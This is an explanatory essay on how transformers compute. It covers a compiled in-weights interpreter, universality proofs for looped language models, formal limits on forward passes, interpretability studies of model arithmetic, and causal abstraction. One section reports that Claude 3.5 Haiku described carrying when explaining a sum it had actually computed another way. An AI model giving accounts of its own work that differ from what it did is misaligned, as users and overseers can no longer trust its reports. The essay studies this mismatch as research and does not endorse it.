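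The post left many readers unsure how the interpreter got into the weights. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", but in the next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". Maxim AI's *Computation Beyond Tool Use* says that Percepta trained the network. u1hcw9nx (2026) shared the post on Hacker News as *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference*. One commenter there also thought the network had been trained, and another replied that it had not been trained at all.

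The second commenter was right. Percepta's software calculated the weights from a description of the interpreter. By 25 March Percepta had released the code with the description "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". A third party's partial port of that code, *mlx-transformer-vm*, lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts still to be done. GPT-6 Astra also wrote out the Breakout network's weights without training, but that network contains one fixed strategy, while Percepta's can run programs its designers never saw.

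Readers on Hacker News also disputed whether such a network could be trained further. They quoted the post's claim that the whole process was differentiable, meaning that one could calculate during training how a small change in any weight would affect the result. One of them, yorwba, objected that hard-max attention isn't differentiable with respect to its keys and queries. If the top two scores are 9 and 8, raising the 8 to 8.1 changes nothing, so there is no signal during training for which way to adjust the weights. The objection is correct, and it undermines one of the main advantages that Percepta's supporters saw over an external interpreter. The sentence containing this claim is missing from the copy of the post saved on 22 March, so Percepta may have withdrawn it.

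Commenters also complained about missing evidence. The post has no table of Sudoku results. One commenter, mike_hearn, said it also lacks the obvious speed comparison with a language model that writes a program and has an ordinary interpreter run it. He said the post's visual demonstration looked faster only because it made Python "absurdly slow".

### Independent versions

Other people have since built similar machines, so Percepta's account is no longer the only evidence that the basic design works. Oskar Austegard, a software architect without a background in machine learning research, produced the austegard.com reconstruction by directing an AI coding system for a day and a half, with only the blog post as a guide. The result had 12 instructions and 964 calculated weights, and it used five of the 18 heads. It could run programs with loops and branches, including one for Fibonacci numbers,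 and on every test program its trace matched that of a conventional interpreter token for token. The code repository, oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, now lists 55 instructions and a way to compile C programs.

Turkcan's Loom takes the looped approach. Its entire state is a fixed-size table of numbers, with columns for memory, instructions and scratch work, whereas Percepta's trace grows as the program runs. Each forward pass executes one instruction. Turkcan fitted Loom's 22 instructions into eight layers by turning them all into subtraction. For instance, the network subtracts −1 to increase a number by 1 and subtracts 0 to copy a number.

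Loom can run a Sudoku solver and a playable game of Snake, both written in C. One tick of Snake takes about 84 forward passes, which is most of a second at the speed Turkcan measured on a gaming graphics card. Turkcan also wrote a conventional interpreter that runs the same instructions without the network, and the results matched on every program tested. He uses the conventional interpreter when a demonstration has to be fast.

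Loom's weights are very different from those of a trained model. In the default version, 99.9% of the 4.7 million weights are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values. Turkcan can name the function of each nonzero weight. Like the Breakout network, Loom therefore shows only what weights can encode, not what training produces.

### Training an interpreter

Austegard's AI system also tried to get the same behaviour by training, through a misunderstanding of what Percepta had done. The trained network learned to fetch the right numbers from the stack but had great trouble adding them. Starting with easier programs raised the number of perfect traces from 0 to 39 out of 50, where it stalled. The write-up attributes the failure to training rather than the architecture, because calculated weights worked immediately in the same kind of network. However, one short attempt without a graphics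 card is weak evidence about training in general.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, got much further the following month. They designed a small language called MicroPy, generated random, meaningless programs in it, and trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to predict the next step of each execution. They then tested it on human-written programs for tasks such as multiplying binary numbers and solving logic puzzles. It predicted every token correctly. The longest test had a trace of 7,552 lines, while no training program had exceeded 128.

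MicroPy avoids the difficulty that stopped Austegard's network because it has no built-in arithmetic. Each step either looks something up or replaces an expression with a simpler one, and addition is a program that works through the numbers bit by bit. Attention is good at lookups, and the rules for replacing expressions are few enough for the training data to cover them all. Xu and colleagues also use software outside the network to delete the intermediate steps of each finished sub-calculation and keep only its result, so the text stays short enough for the model to handle.

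Training can therefore produce an interpreter without anyone having to calculate the weights. But Xu and colleagues trained their model on about 490 billion tokens (250,000 rounds of nearly two million each), all from execution traces chosen to teach this one skill. A chatbot learns from text that people wrote for other reasons, which includes occasional programs but very few step-by-step records of a program running. Finding out whether that kind of training also leaves working procedures in the weights requires examining particular trained models, and researchers have done this by studying how such models add numbers.

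### The aeroplane comparison

Tzamos presents the construction as a remedy for a deep limitation of language models, their inability to compute. When a chatbot needs an exact answer, it usually writes a short program, an external interpreter runs it, and the result goes back into the text. He argues that a model with an interpreter attached still can't compute. He compares this to humans building aeroplanes, which didn't give them the ability to fly because the aeroplane does the flying.

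He is right that it matters where the computation happens. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them without tools loses whatever an external interpreter contributed. Such an interpreter also usually returns only its final output, while Percepta's network produces every intermediate step as text.

The comparison with flight fails because language models can compute without tools, whereas people can't fly at all without aeroplanes. Tzamos wrote in March that even multiplying two numbers was nearly impossible for language models. In October Mohsenvand gave ten models 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. They are more like someone who can do long multiplication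 on paper but uses a calculator to save time and avoid mistakes. Those mistakes are still a reason to want exact computation, since GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers looked just like its right ones.

Moving the interpreter into the weights may also not meet Tzamos's own standard. He suggests pairing a fast network like Percepta's with a slower, general language model. The language model would still write a program and pass it to something else to run, except that a block of weights would now replace the ordinary interpreter. If relying on an ordinary interpreter means the language model can't compute, it is hard to see why relying on a separate network wouldn't mean the same. The visible trace is an advantage, but an ordinary interpreter can print one too.

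Tzamos adds that a system that cannot compute "cannot truly internalize what computation is". He offers no experiment to support this, and his own network is a poor example of a link between computing and understanding computation. It can execute a Sudoku solver flawlessly but can't answer a question about Sudoku or explain what a program is for.

Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, is hard to classify because its computation is split between the model and the software around it. He trained a small language model to do single steps of school arithmetic, such as adding two digits and a carry. The model sees only three squares of a worksheet at a time, so there are 2,446 possible views, and he could check every one. Conventional software moves the view and copies the model's digits onto the sheet. Mohsenvand proves that if this software works correctly, the answers are exact at any length.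 Sketchpad also got all 220 problems right. In long division, the model's weights supply every digit of the result, while the surrounding program runs the outer loop and chooses branches based on the model's outputs.

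## A proof that even an untrained model can carry out any algorithm

Percepta built an interpreter into a network by calculating the weights. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves that Llama 4, a language model from Meta, can carry out any algorithm with its existing weights if software keeps feeding its output back to it. The paper then gets the same result for small untrained networks with random weights.

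### What universal computation means

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. According to the Church-Turing thesis, machines of this kind can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but every known model of computation is consistent with it.

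A Turing machine is *universal* if it can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. Any system that can imitate a universal Turing machine is capable of universal computation, or "Turing-complete". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on models that act through tools, calls Turing-completeness "not too difficult" to achieve and points out that most general-purpose programming languages have it. Lewandowski and colleagues use a universal machine with 15 states and two tape symbols, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. Its whole table has 30 entries, one of which makes it stop.

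### Running a Turing machine on a queue

Unlike a Turing machine, a language model has no head to move along a tape, and it normally adds its output to the end of the text. The proof therefore uses a *Lag system*, described by Hao Wang in 1963, which consists of a queue of symbols and a list of rules. At each step the system reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the queue and deletes the first symbol. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows how to translate any Turing machine into such rules.

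Each symbol in the queue can combine the contents of a tape cell, the machine's state (if the head is on that cell) and a marker used for moving the head. One rule of the 15-state machine is that in state C, reading a 1, it writes 0, moves left and enters state E. Suppose the tape holds 1, 1, 0, the head is on the second cell, and # marks the end:

| Step | First two symbols | Added to the end | Queue afterwards |
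|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1, 1C, 0, # |
| 1 | 1, 1C | 1 | 1C, 0, #, 1 |
| 2 | 1C, 0 | 0E← | 0, #, 1, 0E← |
| 3 | 0, # | 0 | #, 1, 0E←, 0 |
| 4 | #, 1 | # | 1, 0E←, 0, # |
| 5 | 1, 0E← | 1E | 0E←, 0, #, 1E |
| 6 | 0E←, 0 | 0 | 0, #, 1E, 0 |
| 7 | 0, # | 0 | #, 1E, 0, 0 |
| 8 | #, 1E | # | 1E, 0, 0, # |

The second cell now holds 0, and the head is on the first cell in state E. Most steps only move a symbol from the front to the back. Step 2 applies the Turing machine's rule, step 5 passes the state to the cell on the left, and step 6 removes the arrow.

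Moving right takes far more steps than moving left. A rule can change the first symbol of a pair in response to the second, but not the second in response to the first, so information only travels left. To reach the neighbour on the right, a signal has to go all the way round the queue. With *n* symbols in the queue, a move left takes 2*n* steps and a move right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. For 100 symbols, that is 200 steps and 980,400 steps.

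The complete system has 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. Each rule adds one symbol to the queue, except for 14 that add two. The proof depends on those 14 because every step also deletes a symbol, so without them the queue could never grow. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system limited to one output symbol per step is not universal.

### What the model has to get right

To turn the rules into prompts, Lewandowski and colleagues gave each symbol a code of two tokens. They then wrote a system prompt, a block of standing instructions at the top of the model's input, that contains all 1,857 rules. The surrounding software repeats three operations:

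1. It sends the model the system prompt followed by the first two symbols in the queue.
2. It runs the generation loop until the model produces a special end token.
3. It discards the end token, adds the rest of the reply to the end of the queue and moves forward by one symbol.

On each call, the model only has to find one pair in a list and reproduce the output listed for it. It never receives the rest of the queue. With the temperature at zero and the random seeds fixed, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct gave the right output for all 1,857 pairs. If the queue is correct before a step and the model's reply is correct, the queue is correct afterwards, so the rest follows by induction. Mohsenvand's proof for Sketchpad works the same way.

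An automated search found the system prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. The authors had previously done the same for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google has since retired it, so nobody else can check the result. They chose Llama 4 because its weights are public. The proof still depends on the exact set-up, and someone would have to test the 1,857 pairs again on a different chip, where rounding can differ.

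An earlier version of the proof left more of the work to ordinary code. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and used the model as the processor. The model had to handle only 29 different prompts, while conventional code inserted stored values into the prompts, extracted instructions from the replies and updated the position of the head. The prompts were also brittle, and Schuurmans never got the model to handle "if-then-else" reliably. The 2024 paper removed the separate memory and the code that parsed replies, and tested 2,027 rules on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

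### What the untrained networks did

The second half of the 2026 paper uses three kinds of small network: one built on attention, a recurrent network (which carries a running state from one input to the next), and a "meta" network that adjusts some of its own weights as it processes input. Each network starts with random weights, and those starting values stay frozen.

An untrained network can't follow written instructions, so the experiment used a trained *codebook* instead of a system prompt. The codebook assigns a vector to each symbol. The random network receives the vectors for two symbols and produces an output vector, and the software takes the nearest vector in the codebook as the answer. Training adjusted only the codebook, until all 1,857 rules gave the right answer. With 64-entry vectors, this worked for all 30 random initialisations tested. Training was limited to 20,000 rounds,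 and some runs needed only about 1,000.

One objection is that the codebook was trained on exactly the rules that were later tested. At 64 numbers per symbol, it contains about 16,000 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for information about 1,857 rules. Here the rules are largely in the codebook, whereas with Llama 4 they are in the prompt.

But the codebook handles only one symbol at a time, and the right answer depends on a pair, so the frozen network has to combine the two. The experiment shows that a random network mixes its inputs richly enough that well-chosen vectors can turn it into the required lookup table. It doesn't show that an untrained chatbot would respond sensibly to text, and it covers only the networks tested. In 2024, Schuurmans and colleagues conjectured that almost every randomly initialised language model is universal, and these successes support the conjecture but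 don't prove it.

### The limit on a single forward pass

Universality depends on repeating the forward pass. A single pass is much weaker, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only carry out a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is. This is enough for some tasks, such as finding what fraction of the words in a text are "the", since an attention head can average over all the words at once. It is harder to work out where five cups end up after a long list of swaps. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so the natural method needs as many steps as there are swaps.

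Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what theorists have proved about this. Their results depend on precision, the number of bits the network uses for each number:

- If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, one forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and "majority" gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.
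- If precision is constant, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is the same class without majority gates. Circuits of this kind can't even tell whether most of the bits in a long input are 1.

Logarithmic precision is a mild assumption, since it means about 20 bits for a million tokens and one more bit each time the length doubles. The cups problem is probably outside TC⁰. Nobody has proved this, but most complexity theorists believe it.

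Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit, because the sequential work can then continue for as long as the text does. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much difference the number of steps makes. The table combines their results with those in the survey, for an input of *n* tokens and logarithmic precision:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
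|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a machine with finitely many states can, including the cups; nothing that takes much longer than *n*² steps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

The positive results for a limited number of steps assume hard-max attention, as in Percepta's network. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a small change to how the layers normalise their vectors. A 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues covers unlimited steps and uses ordinary softmax attention.

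In these constructions, the transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, then looks up the latest symbol written there. Percepta's network finds a stored value in much the same way.

Written steps made a large difference in practice too, at least for early models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on school maths problems with a model of 6 billion weights. The model solved 20.6% of them when trained to write out its working and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Today's models are far better and have more layers, but each model's number of layers is still fixed.

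These limits do not conflict with the universality proof, because each call to Llama 4 is a short lookup that a single reply can handle, and the loop supplies all the sequential depth.

### The model, the loop and the prompt

Replacing Llama 4 in this system with an ordinary table of 1,857 entries would make the system much faster without changing what it does. Schuurmans and colleagues proved something close to this in 2024, when they showed that the same kind of loop can make a 4-gram model universal. A 4-gram model is a table that predicts each token from the three before it, a technique much older than today's neural networks.

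The loop is harder to replace. It stores the queue, determines which two symbols the model receives, and keeps the process going. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) makes the point more generally. It divides a deployed system into a transformer, a rule for choosing tokens, and a "context manager", which selects the text that goes into the model's input, and shows that the same transformer can have very different powers under different managers. If the manager replaces old text with a summary whenever the input is full, as many coding assistants do, the system has a fixed amount of memory. If it keeps a queue and adds one token per step, memory is proportional to the length of the original input. More flexible managers can make the system universal, and a manager that can run Python does so even if the transformer is useless.

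Lewandowski and colleagues correctly say that their result needs no external memory beyond the string the system is processing. That string is itself external memory, because the software stores it and gives the model two symbols at a time. Each reply goes to the end of a queue outside the model's input, whereas in an ordinary chat it would stay in the input.

The universal computer consists of the model, the loop and the rules in the prompt or codebook. The claim about the model still has content, because the model, not the loop, determines what to write, and getting one needed rule wrong would break the computation. A processor chip isn't universal without memory either, yet people say that it runs programs, and Schuurmans compared the language model to a processor in 2023. It is fair to say that the model can carry out any algorithm in the same sense that a chip can run any program. This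 doesn't imply that a chatbot will correctly work through a long program pasted into a conversation, which has to be tested.

### Finite memory and time

Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking no laptop is universal. This rarely bothers anyone, because a laptop's owner can add storage without redesigning the processor. We can likewise ask whether a longer computation needs a different language model or only more storage.

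Lewandowski and colleagues' system needs only more storage as its queue grows, because every call keeps the same short form. In the theorems that assume growing precision, by contrast, longer inputs eventually require a model that calculates with more digits. Cui and colleagues object that such theorems describe a family of larger and larger models and don't establish that any single model is universal.

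*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision is not universal, even when it writes out its steps. As the text gets longer, the numbers that encode each token's position start to repeat, and small attention weights round to zero. Past some length, the model can no longer do arithmetic correctly. The paper also proves that adding a memory and simple tools makes a universal system possible. This agrees with the result for Llama 4, where the model also works on small pieces of a computation stored elsewhere.

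Finite memory is therefore a weak objection to the 2026 proof. Time is a more practical one, since universality concerns only what a system could eventually compute, however long that takes. At one call per second, a single move to the right in a queue of 100 symbols would take more than 11 days, and the universal machine needs many moves to imitate one step of a useful program.

### Programmability

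*Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* (Poggio and Buchet, 2026) argues from Turing-completeness that language models do more than stitch together likely words. The conclusion may be right, but the argument doesn't support it. A 4-gram model only stitches together likely words, yet it is universal with a suitable loop, and so are the random networks. If systems this simple are universal, universality can't be what people mean when they ask what a model is capable of.

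Lewandowski and colleagues argue that training improves a model's *programmability*, the ease of finding a prompt that produces the behaviour someone wants, though they accept that it isn't what makes the model universal. They programmed Llama 4 using instructions in ordinary language and an automated search for the right wording, but for the random networks they had to train a codebook that no human could read. They say that later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions or reward it for reasoning its way to correct answers, also reduce the work users have to do on their prompts.

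This explains well what training adds, but the paper also draws a stronger conclusion. Other researchers have reported that language models fail at planning or logical reasoning. The paper argues that these failures can't come from an inherent computational limit, because universality guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, so the fault must lie in the prompting. It acknowledges that some problems are undecidable and that others take too long in practice.

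The guarantee is too weak to excuse these failures. It applies to the special loop, not to an ordinary conversation, and the prompt may have to spell out the entire algorithm. With the right loop and input, a model that plays chess badly could imitate a chess engine one rule at a time, but most people wouldn't say it could therefore play chess. Whoever supplied the engine would have done the difficult part. If the guarantee did excuse a model's failures, it would also excuse every failure of a 4-gram model.

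Programmability is closer to what people usually care about, because it accounts for how much the user has to supply. But the paper offers no way to measure programmability for trained models, so we can't yet use it to determine which of two models is more capable, or at what.

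## How trained models add two numbers

Percepta calculated its network's weights, and Llama 4 could imitate a Turing machine because its prompt contained the rules. People supplied the algorithm in both cases, but they don't supply one when they train a chatbot on ordinary text. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and that their developers don't understand most of these strategies.

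Small sums are a good way to test whether those strategies include algorithms. There are only 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a model with billions of weights could memorise every answer. It could also learn to carry, as children do, or use a method that no school teaches. The answers would be the same in each case, and a model can produce the answer to 36 + 59 in one forward pass without any written working, so researchers have to examine the vectors inside the network to find out which method it uses.

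### Clock arithmetic in small networks

Researchers first found a clear procedure in small transformers trained on nothing but *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face: 8 o'clock plus 6 hours is 2 o'clock. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, trace the finding to two papers from 2023, one by Nanda and colleagues and one by Zhong and colleagues. These networks represent each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can store an angle as its sine and cosine and add two angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

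cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 240° and 180°, this gives (−0.5) × (−1) − (−0.866) × 0 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

Training can arrive at such a method suddenly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an effect called *grokking*, in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Measures of its internal complexity usually fall at that point, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a short rule. But the networks that showed this were tiny and trained repeatedly on one kind of problem, which is very different from learning to add from internet text.

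### Two paths to 95

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the year before. Single neurons in such a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the first using 30 million *features*. A feature is a unit that is active only for a fairly specific kind of input, and on average about 235 are active for any one token. The researchers could then diagram which features activated which others for a given prompt. To find out what each arithmetic feature responds to, they ran all 10,000 sums and recorded which ones activated it.

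For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two main paths running side by side:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that particular combination, which activates one for a sum ending in 5.

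The model then combines the two results. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the answer is 95. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4 without changing the answer.

At school we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1 to the tens. The diagram for Haiku contains no carrying step, and the method doesn't need one because the estimate already determines the tens digit.

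The combination features work like the table of one-digit sums that most adults have memorised. That table needs 100 entries, whereas a table of two-digit sums would need 10,000. The researchers also show why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a feature detected a sum of 5 directly from the two digits, so that both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 activated it. The contributions of those four digits would then add up to more than twice the threshold. But the same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those wrong pairs would activate the feature too. The model therefore has to recognise particular combinations first and then group them by their sum.

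### Interfering with the paths

A diagram like this could be plausible even if the network works some other way. The researchers therefore tested it by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time and observing the effect on the rest. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. With high confidence, the model then output 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate and left the last digit unchanged.

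These results support two separate paths, but they don't fit the diagram exactly. If reversing "ends in 6" makes the model add 9 to itself, then reversing "ends in 9" should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. The imitation network also has an average error of about 22% in reproducing the model's internal vectors, and the researchers named and grouped the features by hand.

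The strongest evidence comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The combination feature for 6 and 9 was also active in an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so predicting the year of volume 36 in effect requires adding 36 to 1959. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the last-digit path implies. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. A memorised list of answers to questions of the form "36 + 59" would not have helped with either prediction.

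Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. It correctly completed the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. The features for 4 + 5 normally push the model towards answering 9. Here, other features that detect the type of expression led it to use the 9 in the multiplication instead.

### Doing a sum and describing it

The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They repeated the analysis on this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with one path estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit.

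The method Haiku described works for adding 36 and 59, but Haiku used a different one. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying, but it learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions. Nothing in training required its explanations to match its method. Anthropic compares this to people, who can't find out how their brains work by introspection either.

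So asking a model to explain an answer it has already given is a poor way to find out which algorithm it used. Haiku had already written 95 when it gave its explanation. When a model writes out the carrying before it answers, the written digits become part of the input for later forward passes, and the model can use them.

### One adder for numbers, months and weekdays

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model from Meta, ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier researchers had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle internally, and the small networks had used clock arithmetic, so it was natural to expect Llama to work out the answer by moving round a 12-month circle.

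When asked which month is six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. To show this, the researchers copied the part of the model's internal vector that holds the result into an unrelated addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, and never a month. In some cases it answered 114, perhaps because questions about months never require it to keep track of the hundreds. Three months and fifteen months after December are both March, but copying the two results produced different numbers, so the model hadn't yet reduced the sum to a month.

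The experiment also explains some of the model's mistakes. The model often gets "twenty months after October" wrong. For the month questions it had answered incorrectly, copying the internal result into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and failed only in the last step, converting a number like 30 into a month.

Llama uses the same trigonometry as the small networks, but with periods suited to decimal numbers. It represents a sum on several circles at once, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. If the sum is 95, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit and the circle with period 100 gives the approximate size. In the network's 18th layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's total, carry out much of this computation for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into separate groups,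 one for each period.

Haiku's two paths seem to be a coarser description of a similar method, in which short circles fix the last digit and long circles fix the size. Researchers disagree about how orderly the method is. Nikankin and colleagues, who had studied individual neurons, called a model's arithmetic a "bag of heuristics", or many rough rules that each favour some answers and together usually pick the right one. Kantamneni and Tegmark described it as a set of clocks. Anthropic's diagrams contain many rough rules, but also some features that don't fit the clocks, such as one for numbers that start with 95. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons look more like a single mechanism than a collection of separate rules. However, they had to exaggerate the circles tenfold to control the model's answers, so other parts of the network probably also contribute.

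Heuristics can make up an algorithm. Estimating the size, looking up the last digit and combining the two is a definite procedure, even if each estimate is rough. It is harder to tell whether a network really follows a procedure or researchers have merely found a way to describe it as doing so.

### Rocks, walls and the right kind of cause

Philosophers had this problem long before language models existed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from an early proposal by Hilary Putnam. On this view, a physical system implements a computation if we can match the system's states to the computation's states so that one sequence mirrors the other.

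Putnam himself later argued that this is far too easy to satisfy. A rock's atoms are always moving, so its exact physical state is different at every moment. We could label its state at noon "36 and 59", its state a second later "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and its state a second after that "95". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the steps of a sum in the right order, and we could label its states to match any other program just as easily. John Searle made the same point about a wall, which contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the word processor WordStar. If rocks and walls implement every program, saying that Haiku implements addition means nothing.

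David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels cover only the states the rock actually went through. A system that adds 36 and 59 must also be one that would have produced 96 if the first number had been 37. Nothing about the rock makes that true. We could label its states for the second sum too, but only after seeing what they were. Chalmers also required the computation's state to have several parts, each matched to its own part of the physical system, with the parts affecting one another as the program specifies. In a machine that adds by carrying, for example, some part has to hold the carry, and changing the carry has to change the tens digit.

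*Causal abstraction* is a more precise version of this idea, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on the insides of neural networks. Geiger and colleagues use it to define implementation. They treat both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables in which some determine others. The network implements the algorithm if there is a way to translate the network's states into the algorithm's so that changing a variable has the same effect in both. In symbols:

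τ(Run(*L* after change *i*)) = Run(*H* after change ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates a change *i* in the network into the corresponding change in the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm with that change.

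A toy network shows how this works. Suppose the algorithm is to add the tens, add the ones and then add the two totals. For 36 + 59, the tens total *T* is 30 + 50 = 80, the ones total *U* is 6 + 9 = 15, and the answer is 95. Suppose also that the network has two neurons in the middle, with values *T* + 3*U* and *T* − *U*, and outputs half their sum. Neither neuron holds the ones total, but we can recover it by subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by 4.

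To test whether the network uses the ones total as the algorithm does, we take it from another sum, 21 + 43, and insert it into this one:

| | 36 + 59 | 21 + 43 | 36 + 59, with the ones total from 21 + 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens total *T* | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Ones total *U* | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| First neuron, *T* + 3*U* | 125 | 72 | 92 |
| Second neuron, *T* − *U* | 65 | 56 | 76 |
| Output, half the sum of the neurons | 95 | 64 | 84 |

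With a ones total of 4, the algorithm gives 80 + 4 = 84, which matches the network's output. The two match for every other pair of sums too, because [(*T* + 3*U*) + (*T* − *U*)] / 2 is always *T* + *U*. The network therefore implements this algorithm. Swapping a single neuron could not have shown this, because replacing only the first neuron's 125 with 72 gives an output of 68.5, which isn't the answer to any sum.

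Real networks also spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually have to translate the neurons' activity into other variables before they can test an explanation. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both "same" or both "different". No group of neurons corresponded to "the first pair match". But when the researchers rotated the network's vectors in a suitable way, they found variables for each pair that behaved as the obvious algorithm requires.

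### When the translation does the work

The toy network also passes a test for carrying, though it only adds two totals and doesn't seem to carry. We can relabel a ones total of 15 as "carry 1, write 5" and a ones total of 4 as "carry 0, write 4" without losing information. Suppose we then replace only the carry in 36 + 59 with the carry from 21 + 43, which is 0. The school method gives 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 tens and a last digit of 5, so 85. In the network, this change reduces the ones total from 15 to 5. The neurons become 95 and 75, and the output is also 85.

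The first translation only multiplied and added, which makes it *linear*. The second isn't linear, because the label jumps when the total reaches 10. It matters which kinds of translation we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible translation is acceptable, a network that correctly performs a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof also assumes, mainly, that the network is large enough, that its layers lose no information about the input and that each layer can lead to every possible output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider these assumptions realistic for language models.

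They also trained flexible, non-linear translations and tested them on language models. The task was to complete sentences. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the right answer is Juana. Under a non-linear translation, even models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all, perfectly matched a simple algorithm for it. The translation must have supplied the algorithm, much as the labels did for the rock. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

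Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition. We can use even a very contrived translation to predict which changes to the network will have which effects, and they think this is enough for a minimal sense of "implements". But they add that an implementation in this sense may explain very little. We usually want to know what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried, and we have no reason to expect a contrived translation to work on those. Sutter and colleagues similarly concede that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs.

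Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that allowing only linear translations, as most researchers do in practice, doesn't solve this problem. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing. The model also has a direction in its vectors that determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear translation can combine the two into one variable. Swapping that variable between sentences then changes the verb, as if the model chose "is" for men and "are" for women, which it never does. They also found false variables of this kind in real models, including in two-digit addition.

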